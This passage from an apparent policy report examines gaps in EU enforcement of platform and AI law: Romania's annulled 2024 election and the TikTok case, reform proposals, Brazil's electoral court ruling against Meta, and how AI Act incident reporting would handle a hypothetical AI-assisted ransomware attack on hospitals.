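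Ciolacu supported the decision, and the National Liberals considered it necessary. Both had lost in the first round, so their support is weak evidence that the ruling was justified. A stronger defence is that campaign rules exist to give candidates equal chances, and the Venice Commission accepts that these rules would lose their effect if a judge could never act on a gross breach. The Court also had only two days, and if it had waited, it would have had to decide whether to remove a president-elect. *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025), a law journal article, places the ruling between a militant defence of democracy and judicial overreach, and finds some merit in both descriptions.

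The argument that the Court lacked time is only partly persuasive. It explains why the judges could not hold a full inquiry in December, but much of the haste came from the decision to keep the intelligence secret until 4 December. If Iohannis had released it on 28 November, the candidates could have responded and the Court could have considered it in its first ruling.

The annulment also penalized the wrong people. Voters lost their ballots and Lasconi lost her place in the run-off, while TikTok lost nothing. The Court could not order the company to change its feed, hand over data or pay a fine. The Commission could in principle do all three, but its findings could not settle whether the first round had been fair. If the Court had waited for those findings, Romania would still have had no valid result two years later.

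### The repeat election of May 2025

The government changed the campaign rules by emergency ordinance in January 2025. Online election material had to carry a clear label, and very large platforms had five hours to carry out the electoral bureau's removal decisions. Platforms that failed to comply risked fines of 1% to 5% of their turnover. These rules came nine months before the EU's Political Advertising Regulation applied in full.

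In the spring campaign the bureau ordered the removal of many posts, and platforms responded by hiding posts from users in Romania. Because the bureau interpreted political advertising broadly, its orders in April also reached private citizens who had expressed a political opinion without being paid, whereas in November an important candidate's videos had escaped the labelling rules. The five-hour limit and a fine tied to turnover give companies a strong incentive to comply before questioning an order. There seem to be no public figures on how often each platform met the limit or refused an order.

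The ordinance is also hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling against general national duties for platforms based in other member states, and with the DSA's rules on orders. A company could have challenged the fines on those grounds.

Georgescu could not stand in the rerun because the electoral bureau rejected his candidacy in March 2025 and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision two days later. The Venice Commission had found in 2009 that most of its member states allowed a candidate whose violations led to an annulment to stand again, although a criminal conviction may bar someone. Georgescu had not been convicted in this matter.

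George Simion, a nationalist who had backed Georgescu, won the first round of the rerun on 4 May 2025. Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, won the run-off on 18 May with 53.6% of the vote, on a turnout of 64.7%. He took office on 26 May, after Romania had spent five months under an incumbent whose term had expired and then an acting president. Turnout was higher than in the annulled vote, which suggests that the annulment did not discourage people from voting. Simion's first-round lead suggests that much of Georgescu's support did not depend on hidden accounts, although months of anger at the annulment may also have increased that lead.

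### The TikTok case after two years

According to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case concerns TikTok's duty to assess and reduce risks to elections. Albert identifies its main subjects as the recommender system's exposure to coordinated or automated manipulation and TikTok's policy on political advertising, which influencers had evaded by taking payment for posts. The Commission is also examining whether TikTok took enough account of regional and linguistic differences.

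The case was still open in October 2026, without preliminary findings or a fine. Lupu puts the maximum fine at close to two billion dollars. On 6 November 2026 the Commission told TikTok to change its feed, but over the way it draws users into ever more similar content, not over Romania (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

According to Regnier, one reason for the length of the election case is that the Commission is also using evidence from other European elections to judge how TikTok behaves during campaigns. This may produce a sounder decision, since the legal question is whether the company managed risks diligently, not whether it changed the result of one election. The wider evidence also makes an answer about Romania less likely. If TikTok offered binding commitments and the Commission accepted them, the case could close without an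 official finding on what happened in November 2024.

Secret evidence is another likely difficulty, because Romania may not want TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, to read Romanian intelligence in the Commission's file. KPMG, TikTok's auditor under the DSA, declined to give an opinion on the company's 2024 risk assessment, arguing that it would need to know the criteria behind the Commission's open proceedings against TikTok.

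### The Romanian prosecutions

Romania's general prosecutor began investigating the election interference in December 2024. Peșchir, the businessman named in the notes, spent time in custody in 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters, which he denied.

The most prominent trial concerns an alleged plot that came after the annulment, so even a conviction would reveal little about whether the first round was fair. On 6 August 2026 the High Court cleared the way for the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others for actions against the constitutional order, as Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*. Potra's group had allegedly prepared to infiltrate the protests that followed the annulment and provoke violence, according to Mares (2026) in *Călin Georgescu va fi judecat pe fond* ("Călin Georgescu will be tried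 on the merits"). The case was back before the Bucharest Court of Appeal on 27 October 2026.

Police stopped Georgescu in traffic on 21 September 2026 as part of a third criminal case (Ionescu and Hera, 2026, *În ce dosare penale mai este vizat Călin Georgescu*, "In which other criminal cases Călin Georgescu is a target"). No court appears to have ruled yet on who paid for the TikTok campaign.

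## Proposals for closing the gaps, and the objections to them

In Romania, different institutions had power over the election and over TikTok. Reformers have since proposed that the Commission act faster, that a less political enforcer replace it, or that the state holding the election get new powers.

| Proposal | Power that would move, and to whom | Legal change | Gap it would narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
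| Macron's letter | None through guidelines; a share in enforcement for states if lawmakers went further | New guidelines, or an amended DSA for the larger step | Late power |
| European Democracy Shield | None | None | Late power, through earlier warnings |
| Independent enforcement agency | Investigations and fines, from the Commission to the agency | A new regulation and changes to several existing ones | Late power, if its deadlines hold |
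| Urgent powers for the voting state's coordinator | Temporary orders, to the voting state | An amended DSA | Power elsewhere |
| Early designation, with penalties | None; states would have to set up authorities they already owe | Amended regulations, or a treaty change for quick fines | No authority |

None of these proposals covers cases where no authority has the power to act, such as a private supporter's unlabelled deepfake under the AI Act. National parliaments can pass laws for those cases, as the French and Italian parliaments have.

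### Macron's letter and the Democracy Shield

President Macron wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 16 March 2026, 27 days before Hungary voted and about a year before France's presidential election. According to Tar and Bertuzzi's report on the letter, he wanted an urgent update of the election guidelines, stricter controls on algorithms and a stronger role for member states.

The Commission could update the guidelines on its own, and it published a draft almost eight months later. The draft partly addresses algorithms, with tests before national elections and a record of ranking changes. It gives states little beyond a report from each company after the vote. Giving states real enforcement powers would conflict with the DSA, which reserves enforcement of the risk duties to the Commission, and guidelines cannot change that.

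Some evidence supports the demand for stricter control of algorithms. The Brazilian Report, a news service on Brazil, describes an audit of 323 automated TikTok accounts during the 2024 US presidential race. Accounts set up to look Republican received about 11.5% more material matching their leanings than accounts set up to look Democratic, and engagement figures did not explain the gap. But an audit like this cannot show whether the company intended the difference, and no one can enforce neutral ranking until lawmakers agree on what it is.

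The Commission presented the European Democracy Shield in November 2025. The measures listed in Digital Watch's *Strengthening democracy in the digital age* (2025) are mostly guidance, networks and voluntary commitments. They include a network of fact-checkers covering all EU languages, a wider mandate for EDMO to monitor elections, a voluntary network of influencers who learn the campaign rules, and the DSA crisis protocol that regulators were still discussing a year later.

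The Shield also has a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which opened in February 2026. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) describes it as a voluntary hub for early warnings and shared information, with no enforcement powers. It could still have helped in 2024, when accounts in other member states appeared to target Romanians abroad and no authority was responsible for investigating. A warning from the centre would have reached several governments at once, but none of them could have ordered TikTok to change its feed.

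### An enforcement agency outside the Commission

Zenner and Koomen count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that help apply them at EU level. They sort earlier reform plans into plans for coordination forums, which are legally safe but weak, and plans for independent authorities, which could enforce the law but might need a treaty change. The think tank CERRE has proposed one such authority, and the Renew Europe and Green groups in the European Parliament have backed versions limited to the DSA.

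One proposal would start with a coordination forum and then turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency into a Digital Enforcement Agency. The agency would investigate, audit and fine the largest platforms and the makers of the most powerful AI models. The Commission would still decide which companies fall under the strictest rules. The new agency would have 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission's own enforcement teams. About 80 would work on "democratic integrity" and supervise seven or eight companies.

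The main legal obstacle is the Court of Justice's 1958 *Meroni* ruling that EU agencies may not exercise wide policy-making discretion. The Court relaxed this in 2014 for powers that the law defines precisely and judges can review. Zenner and Koomen therefore think a regulation based on Article 114 TFEU would be enough, although they concede that some constitutional tension would remain. They want to tie the reform to the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, since governments resist new bodies less when they are already reorganising existing ones.

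They also want fixed deadlines, modelled on the 12 to 15 months that newer rules allow for cross-border GDPR cases. Cases would then finish much faster than the Commission's case against X, but would still take several times as long as a campaign. An agency could finish more cases between elections, but it would do little about a platform that changed its feed during a campaign unless it used interim measures more readily than the Commission has.

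### Emergency orders by the voting state

One way to give states a stronger role would be to let the coordinator of the voting country issue a temporary order to a platform based elsewhere. Data protection authorities already have a similar power under Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets them take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months, even against a company that another country supervises.

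Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used this power in July 2023 to restrict Meta's behavioural advertising aimed at Norwegian users. A fine of one million kroner a day began a month later. In October the European Data Protection Board instructed the Irish authority to impose a ban across the European Economic Area. A similar power for elections might let a coordinator freeze changes to a recommender system, or restore earlier settings, until the polls close. The fine would have to start much sooner than in Norway, because Spain's official campaign, for example, lasts only fifteen days.

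Lawmakers would have to amend the DSA, though not the treaties. Zenner and Koomen note that Ireland guards its role as host to most of the American platforms, so it would probably object. The DSA took 38 months to go from the Commission's proposal to full application. At that pace, an amendment proposed in November 2027, when the Commission aims to finish its evaluation of the law, would apply from January 2031.

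Emergency powers could also lead national authorities and the Commission to make conflicting decisions. In November 2024 the deputy head of Romania's coordinator called for TikTok's suspension while the Commission was still collecting information. If the coordinator had been able to order a suspension, TikTok might have been banned in Romania while the Commission's inquiry had not yet found a breach. A workable law would have to specify whose decision prevails and set a deadline, in hours, for the Commission to overrule a national order.

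### Penalties for missing authorities

The simplest proposal is to make states appoint and empower their authorities on time. Hungary did not do this for political advertising, and Spain did not do it for the DSA.

EU law makes it difficult to penalize member states quickly. Under Article 260(3) TFEU, the Court of Justice may fine a state in its first judgment if the state has failed to notify the measures that put a directive into national law. The DSA and the Political Advertising Regulation are regulations, so the Commission normally has to win one case and then bring another before the Court can impose a fine. Extending Article 260(3) would need a treaty change, which every member state must ratify. The Commission could instead ask the Court for interim measures while a case is pending. The Court used this procedure in 2021 to order Poland to pay €1 million a day over its disciplinary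 system for judges, but a late appointment is a much less serious breach.

A default authority would help voters more than a fine on their government. Lawmakers could provide that an existing body, such as the data protection authority, takes over on the day a state misses its deadline for designating an authority. This would not supply staff or money, and a body suddenly given a large task may do it badly, but platforms and complainants would at least know whom to contact.

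### Power over elections without a treaty change

Opponents of a larger EU role can point out that the member states were never asked to transfer power over campaigns. A treaty change needs every state's consent, but a law based on Article 114 needs only a qualified majority in the Council, so a government can lose a vote on rules that shape its own elections. The Commission's role also grows through steps that each look small, from asking companies to assess risks, to recommending how they rank disputed claims, to a test before every national election. An agency with a department for democratic integrity would be a further step, and Zenner and Koomen would consider letting it restrict platforms that systematically interfere in European democracy.

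Supporters reply that these laws apply to companies rather than candidates, and leave the ballot, the count and the result to the member states. Governments have also asked the EU to do more, as twelve did before the 2025 German election. Macron wanted stricter rules too, but with a larger national role.

A government's request is not the same as consent under the treaties, and a later government may regret it. But this objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Rules on who paid for an advertisement or whether an account is genuine resemble ordinary market regulation, while recommendations on lawful political content come much closer to regulating the campaign itself. Emergency powers for national coordinators would instead shift power towards the states. Zenner and Koomen seem to accept part of the objection, because they would give their agency a mandate over democratic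 resilience only after lawmakers had adopted a binding legal basis for it.

### The Commission as a political enforcer

The Commission proposes laws, negotiates trade agreements and distributes money, and its members are politicians nominated by national governments. During the Hungarian campaign, it was suing Orbán's government while supervising the platforms that carried his party's messages. Even if every official acted impartially, his voters had some reason to doubt that the Commission was neutral.

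The best evidence of political influence on the Commission concerns leniency towards companies. Zenner and Koomen write that after American tariff threats in 2025, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. In early 2026 von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine against Google that officials had already prepared. These delays show that political considerations can affect when the Commission enforces a law, which matters a great deal during an election campaign, but they don't show that it favoured a candidate.

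The Commission's defenders can answer that the EU courts review its decisions and that the European Parliament can dismiss it. An independent agency would be harder to remove if it misjudged an election. Its independence would also depend on appointments, and under Zenner and Koomen's plan the Commission would draw up the shortlist for the agency's chair. They list several disputes over earlier appointments to EU and national bodies. An agency seems the better enforcer for cases that take a year, but an order in the last week of a campaign would be easier to defend if it came from a judge rather than the agency or the Commission.

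### Governments and their opponents

The people most interested in removing a post before election day are often in government. They may control the police, influence the regulator and know that a court will not restore the post until after the vote. Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office investigated people in the name of protecting voters. Romania's electoral bureau was not acting for a ruling party, but its 2025 orders still reached private citizens who had only given an opinion. If Hungary's coordinator had held emergency powers in April 2026, the regulator's president, whom the prime minister nominates, could have used them against the opposition's accounts.

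The DSA requires coordinators to be independent, but several states appointed theirs late or left them without powers despite their legal obligations, and others may appoint loyal ones. Limiting what an emergency order can do would offer better protection. A law could allow a coordinator to freeze a platform's settings for all parties but not to remove a named candidate's posts. It could also require the order to be published the same day and approved by a judge within a day or two. These limits would make the power less useful against a single fake video, but national court orders are already available for that.

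### The American charge of censorship

US officials make the broader accusation that the DSA itself censors speech. *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, a July 2025 report by the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee, argues that the law's vague risk duties and large fines push companies to suppress lawful political speech, and that European pressure also limits what Americans can say because platforms usually apply one set of rules worldwide. According to the report, an exercise at a Commission workshop treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA. The committee's chair renewed the accusation on the eve of the Hungarian vote.

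The Commission's record of penalties offers little support for this. It fined X over transparency and researchers' access to data, and its case against Meta on scams concerns fake advertisers. A workshop exercise is not a decision, and under the DSA, EU or national law determines whether a post is illegal.

*Favouring Platforms over Citizens?* (Falkner, 2026) compares the final DSA with 664 statements by politicians, companies and campaigners, reported by two specialist Brussels news outlets from 2019 to 2022. On the four most disputed subjects, including illegal and harmful content, lawmakers consistently chose options close to what the platforms wanted.

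Her study shows that the DSA is milder than many people wanted. It does not fully answer the American critics, because she appears to count stronger duties on harmful content as a gain for citizens, which they would call a loss. An analysis of the law's text also cannot show what officials say to companies in private, and that part of the charge remains hard to test while so many of those exchanges are confidential.

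The US government has its own interest, since it is defending American companies and has threatened tariffs on their behalf. It has also made the same charge against Brazil, which has a very different system. In August 2026, under secretary of state Sarah Rogers called X's compliance with a Brazilian election rule "censorship".

### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises the country's elections, writes campaign rules, judges complaints and can order a platform to act nationwide. In the EU, several national bodies and the Commission share those tasks.

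The rule that Rogers criticised forbids platforms to recommend candidates' posts to people who do not follow them. According to The Brazilian Report, X built a filter to apply the rule, and the filter deletes nothing. Paid promotion remains legal if buyers identify the campaign. The situation in the EU has been almost the reverse since 2025, because Google and Meta refuse political advertisements while their feeds still spread candidates' unpaid posts. Renata Gil, a judge at the court, replied to Rogers that the rule removes no posts and only stops artificial distribution. The rule does favour candidates who already have many followers or can afford advertising.

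Platforms with more than five million Brazilian users also had to file plans by 16 August for handling court orders, detecting coordinated fake accounts and stopping chatbots from favouring a candidate. *Brazil's Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans. Can It Enforce Them?* (Martins, 2026) reports that part of each plan is public and that a company that files none may lose the right to carry political advertising.

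The court's main test came from Meta. Arnaudo (2026) recounts in *In Brazil's Runoff, Lula Faces Bolsonaro, Trump—and Big Tech* that Meta blocked President Lula's campaign account on Instagram on 23 September and restored it six days later without an explanation. On 4 October, Lula's rival Flávio Bolsonaro won the first round by 47% to 45%. Lula's campaign then accused Meta of limiting the reach of Lula's posts and said that Meta's AI tool on WhatsApp produced campaign images for Bolsonaro but not for Lula.

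On 15 October, ten days before the runoff, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta not to restrict political content in a way that created an imbalance between the two candidates, and to apply identical criteria to both in its AI tool. The penalty for disobedience was 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, according to Savarese (2026), *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta*. The full court unanimously upheld the order the next day, according to Richter (2026), *TSE decide manter ordem para Meta garantir isonomia a candidatos* ("Electoral court upholds order for Meta to ensure equal treatment of candidates"). Meta denied any bias and blamed technical faults. By 20 October it had promised that staff would check any automatic block on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, according to ABC News' *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula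 and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (2026).

Not all the orders helped Lula. Morales (2026), in *Court Gives Meta 24 Hours on Lula Channel*, describes one that demanded information about a WhatsApp channel supporting him. The court fined Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.46 million) on 10 November, after Lula had won the runoff. Lourenço (2026), in *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season*, writes that Meta had missed deadlines and given generic or incomplete answers, some in a foreign language. The fine was about 1.44% of what the 2026 campaigns declared spending with Meta. It was far smaller than the €120 million the Commission demanded from X, but the court imposed it 26 days after the order.

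The court could make Meta respond during the campaign, but voters still went to the polls without knowing whether the feeds were fair. The judges found no proof that Meta had deliberately favoured either candidate and said that proving it would take stronger evidence in a separate case. The federal police are still investigating. EU DisinfoLab nonetheless thought it striking that Meta explained itself publicly in Brazil to an extent rarely seen in Europe.

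Brazilian critics mostly object to how the court acquired its powers. In the Gazeta do Povo column *Mais do que falha da plataforma, caso Meta revela "improviso" regulatório* (2026) ("More than a platform failure, the Meta case reveals regulatory 'improvisation'"), the research group Instituto Sivis points out that electoral law provides no fines for platforms and forbids the court to invent penalties. The judges therefore turned their own rules into court orders and fined Meta for disobeying the orders. The column also says that speech suffered because Meta's systems could not separate election advertising from other political advertising, so the company blocked advertisements by charities, news media and public bodies throughout the last week before the runoff.

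Vilela (2026), in *Esquerda enfrenta "censura" da Meta após apoiar revisão do Marco Civil* ("Left faces Meta 'censorship' after backing revision of internet law"), blames such excessive blocking on a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that made platforms liable for more of what users post. Chade (2026), in *UN Presses Meta Over Manipulation in Brazil's Election*, reports that UN experts criticized Meta instead and asked it to examine whether its systems had disproportionately restricted one side.

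Martins also raises concerns about the court. Its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, owes his Supreme Court seat to Jair Bolsonaro, the father of candidate Flávio Bolsonaro. In June, Nunes Marques granted a request from Flávio's campaign to suppress a poll that showed Flávio losing support. The unanimous rulings against Meta suggest that a panel of judges can check the court's president, but he decided the poll request alone.

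An EU member state could copy only part of this system. A general ban on recommending candidates would conflict with the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling if it applied to platforms based in another member state. An order to one company about one campaign is more likely to be lawful, although the Commission's exclusive power over risk duties might still block it.

Concentrating the powers also exposes one institution to every complaint about the election. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and sought to annul the result, after a late decision to extend voting caused chaos at some polling places. Such requests go to the electoral court, so he had to bring his case to the judges who had just spent ten days policing the platforms during his campaign.

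## What elections show about other AI risks governed at two levels

Hospitals, power grids, police forces and armies are mostly national responsibilities, while EU law governs many of the AI systems that can serve or harm them. This split resembles the one between national elections and EU platform law, so similar gaps may appear. No study seems to have tested this directly, so much of the comparison is inferred from the text of the AI Act.

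### National security and unreleased models

The AI Act creates a large area in which no EU authority has power. Article 2(3), as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whoever does the work, including a private contractor that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence service.

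The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If the police use the same software to look for burglars, the Act applies to that use. A commercial chatbot also remains covered even if a foreign army misuses it, because the company still sells it to other customers.

Governments have a stronger legal claim over national security than over elections, because the treaties reserve it to them by name. Even so, the Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, that a state cannot set EU law aside merely by citing national security. But that case concerned duties placed on telecoms companies. When an intelligence service uses its own AI on its own citizens, only national oversight bodies can check it, and in some states they are weak.

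The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear how far this exempts a powerful model that a company has trained but not released. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which would make some of the company's duties apply before release. A company could argue that guidelines cannot override an exclusion written into the law.

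### Authorities that states have not appointed

Member states had to designate their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello's mapping in *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, last updated in March 2026, shows that several had still not named a market surveillance authority. The Commission had opened no infringement proceedings over the missing authorities, although it had taken five states to court over the DSA. The states without a market surveillance authority were in the same position as Hungary, which had no authority for political advertising during its 2026 campaign.

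An appointed authority may also lack the people to do the work. Zenner and Koomen write that most states do not have the expertise to supervise the AI Act or NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for hospitals, energy companies and other essential services. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission warned 19 states that they had not fully put NIS2 into national law.

The EU responded to the missing AI authorities by postponing the high-risk rules. An election cannot be postponed in this way, and Hungary voted on schedule. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites the burden on companies. The delay is fair to companies, because they could hardly comply with standards that did not exist. But in the meantime it leaves job applicants and benefit claimants without the Act's protection against faulty high-risk systems,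 and it has no consequences for the late governments.

### Two channels for serious incidents

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly has one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious harm to property or the environment;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

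A distorted election is not on the list, though a breach of data protection law during a campaign might qualify under the last heading.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that controls a water supply. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the state where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider finds a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is ten days if someone died and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission.

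The European Commission had to give companies guidance on these reports by August 2025, but in November 2025 it still listed the guidance as in preparation. The high-risk rules apply only from December 2027, so few reports are likely before then.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act does not set a deadline in days or specify which states' authorities must be told. Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that adds deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

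The 2026 amendments changed the first channel for companies that make both a high-risk system and the model it runs on. These companies report incidents to the AI Office instead of the state where the incident happened. Under Article 75(1a), the AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the state where the provider or its legal representative is based, but the article does not require it to inform the state where people were harmed. If a recruitment tool from an American company with its EU seat in Dublin unlawfully rejected thousands of Portuguese applicants, the AI Office would be required to inform Ireland but not Portugal.

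The AI Office can still tell Lisbon, and probably would. Lawmakers also kept several sensitive uses under national supervision, including systems for critical infrastructure, police and border control, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Still, they copied a weakness of election law into the AI Act, because the authority in the company's home state is better informed than the one in the state that suffers the harm.

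### An attack on hospitals in two states

Suppose criminals use a commercial AI agent to find weaknesses in hospital software and write ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays. One night the ransomware disables hospitals in Portugal and Slovakia. Surgeons cancel operations, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another hospital. The same American company made the agent and its underlying model, so the AI Office supervises both.

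| Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital, under NIS2 | The national cybersecurity authority or response team | First warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 |
| Each hospital, if it lost patient data | The national data protection authority | 72 hours |
| The national cybersecurity authority | The other affected state and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Without undue delay |
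| The company behind the model, under Article 55 | The AI Office, and national authorities "as appropriate" | Without undue delay; two to ten days under the voluntary code |
| The maker of a hospital's own high-risk AI system, if that system failed | The authority of the state where it failed | Two to 15 days under Article 73 |

These reports may never be linked. The hospitals know that someone attacked them, but not that the attackers used AI. The company may find suspicious requests in its logs without knowing which hospitals the code reached. It might also argue that its agent did not malfunction, although the Act's definition includes indirect harm. The AI Office and ENISA could link the reports by comparing their information, but the incident rules do not give either of them that task.

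Portuguese and Slovak police investigate the crime, while the AI Office investigates whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risk that criminals would use its model this way. The Office can demand documents, test the model, appoint outside experts and ask for access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a concrete risk at EU level. The two national market surveillance authorities have no power over the model, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers.

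The company can act fastest, by closing the attackers' accounts. The Commission decides on any further measures. Under Article 93 it may request new safeguards if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. It may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses either request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation, and Portugal cannot use the Act to take the model off its own market in the meantime.

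Portugal would have more power if the attackers had used a small firm's product built on another company's model. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act can give the company at most 15 working days to correct it. If the company doesn't, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market. Other states and the Commission then have three months to object. If one does, the Commission has up to six months from the notification of the ban to decide, and if it upholds the ban, every state must restrict the system. This is close to the emergency power that some reformers want for national coordinators under the DSA, but the AI Act gives it to national authorities only over many small providers, not over the companies whose products reach the most people.

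Article 346 TFEU allows Portugal to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and NIS2 contains a similar exception. The government could decline to reveal which foreign government it suspects, how its intelligence service identified the model, or whether its own agencies already knew about the flaw in the hospital software. The company has no such right and must answer the AI Office. If Portugal does share secrets, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the recipients to protect them.

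The AI Office might then have to judge the model without the best evidence of how the attackers used it. The Commission already faces a similar problem in the TikTok case, where part of the Romanian evidence is classified.

### When late action still helps

A measure taken after polling day cannot help that election, but safeguards that a company adds two months after an attack on a hospital may prevent the next one. The AI Office has up to four months to answer a national authority, which is slow, but an answer in the fourth month would still be useful in the hospital case.

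This reasoning fails for irreversible harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and publish them, a recall can take the model off the company's servers but can't retrieve the copies. For such risks, the useful work happens before release, much as the useful work on an election happens before the campaign.

It is hard to predict how quickly the AI Office will act, because its exclusive powers over AI systems have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. National regulators can act quickly, as Italy's data protection authority did in 2023 when it issued an emergency order against ChatGPT. Zenner and Koomen mention the order as evidence that some national regulators are far more assertive than others. OpenAI blocked Italian users at once and restored the service about four weeks later,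 with changes. The company had no EU establishment at the time, so any national authority could act under the GDPR. OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, which gives the Irish authority the lead and leaves Italy with much less power over ChatGPT.

### Whether divided enforcement fails in practice

The best evidence on competing powers comes from a survey in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which examines how the DSA fits with other EU laws. The 56 authorities that answered, from 25 states, supervise fields such as digital services, data protection, consumer rights and product safety.

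| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflict of competence with another authority | 77% never or rarely, 21% sometimes, 2% fairly often |
| Provisions of the DSA and other EU laws that overlap | 28 of 56 authorities had found some |
| Provisions that conflict or contradict each other | 6 of 56 |
| Exchange of information with other authorities | 95% |
| Formal cooperation, such as a signed agreement | 46% |

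On this evidence, authorities seldom fight over a case, although the rules they enforce often overlap. De Gregorio and Vicinanza also argue in *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation* that overlap does not always produce conflict and can bring several perspectives to one problem. They give AI-powered political advertising as an example of heavy overlap.

But the survey is a poor test of the other gaps. It covered cases in which two bodies both thought they should act, so it missed those in which neither did. Authorities that had not been set up could not reply, and nobody replied from Hungary or Poland, the two states whose missing authorities mattered most in recent elections. Authorities also have reason to describe their relations with colleagues favourably.

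Some written answers describe gaps between authorities rather than disputes. Ireland's consumer authority complained that its lack of access to the Irish Digital Services Coordinator's working groups and shared files created "silos of information". An Estonian authority worried that the country's data protection inspectorate was not acting on matters outside its own remit. If bodies in the same capital struggle to share files, the Portuguese police and the AI Office will probably struggle too.

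The European Commission also described how the AI Act and the DSA could divide one case. If an online platform includes an AI recruitment tool, the authority in the country where people use the tool supervises it under the AI Act, while the coordinator in the country where the platform has its seat supervises the platform under the DSA. For a very large platform, the two supervisors would be a national authority and the Commission, but since the 2026 amendments the Commission has usually handled both files in such cases. This does not guarantee that its officials read them together. Zenner and Koomen report that the AI Office has struggled to coordinate with the Commission's DSA team on shared problems such as deepfakes.

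Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello looked at the same question from the states' side, tracing how all 27 put four digital laws into practice: the DSA, the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and a 2019 regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses. Every state had to change or adapt at least five national laws. Although only the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act, 21 states passed or proposed legislation on it. Across the four laws, governments wrote detailed rules on penalties and inspections but much less detailed ones on monitoring and cooperation.

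The two lawyers conclude that enforcement returns to the national level whatever design the EU chooses. They ask for designs that account for national institutions from the start and for coordination "with genuine teeth". Their data support the claim about uneven legislation better than the claim about uneven enforcement, because they counted laws and provisions, not the cases that authorities took up or missed. A state may have changed few laws because its existing ones were already sufficient.

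Their finding about penalties still matters for AI risks outside elections. The power to fine is of limited use to a state whose hospitals are under attack. The state needs information about the model and an official in Brussels who responds quickly, and on this evidence states have worked least on that kind of cooperation.

### How banking and health changed after a crisis

Governments have faced the same choice in other fields. According to Zenner and Koomen, the think tank CERRE modelled its proposed digital agency on the EU's banking supervisor. De Gregorio and Vicinanza suggest exploring whether solutions from financial supervision would suit digital law. The comparison with public health is an inference, as are the lessons drawn here from financial supervision and public health.

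Until 2014 each country supervised its own banks. The euro crisis showed that rescuing failing banks could put governments in financial trouble. In June 2012 euro area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put money directly into banks once a single supervisor existed. The Council gave this task to the European Central Bank (ECB) in October 2013, and the ECB took it up in November 2014. It directly supervises just over a hundred large banks, through joint teams of its own staff and national supervisors. National authorities supervise about two thousand smaller banks under the ECB's instructions, and the ECB can take over supervision of any of them.

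The EU made milder changes in health policy. In early 2020 governments closed borders and competed for masks, often without warning one another. Regulation (EU) 2022/2371 on serious cross-border threats to health strengthened the common system for alerts and planning, but left decisions about patients and lockdowns with member states.

| | Banking supervision, 2013–14 | Cross-border health threats, 2022 |
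|---|---|---|
| Treaty basis | Article 127(6) TFEU, by unanimous vote of the Council | Article 168(5) TFEU, which rules out harmonising national laws |
| What moved to the EU level | Licensing of banks, supervision of large ones, the last word on small ones | A common emergency plan, regular review of national plans, the power to declare an EU-wide emergency |
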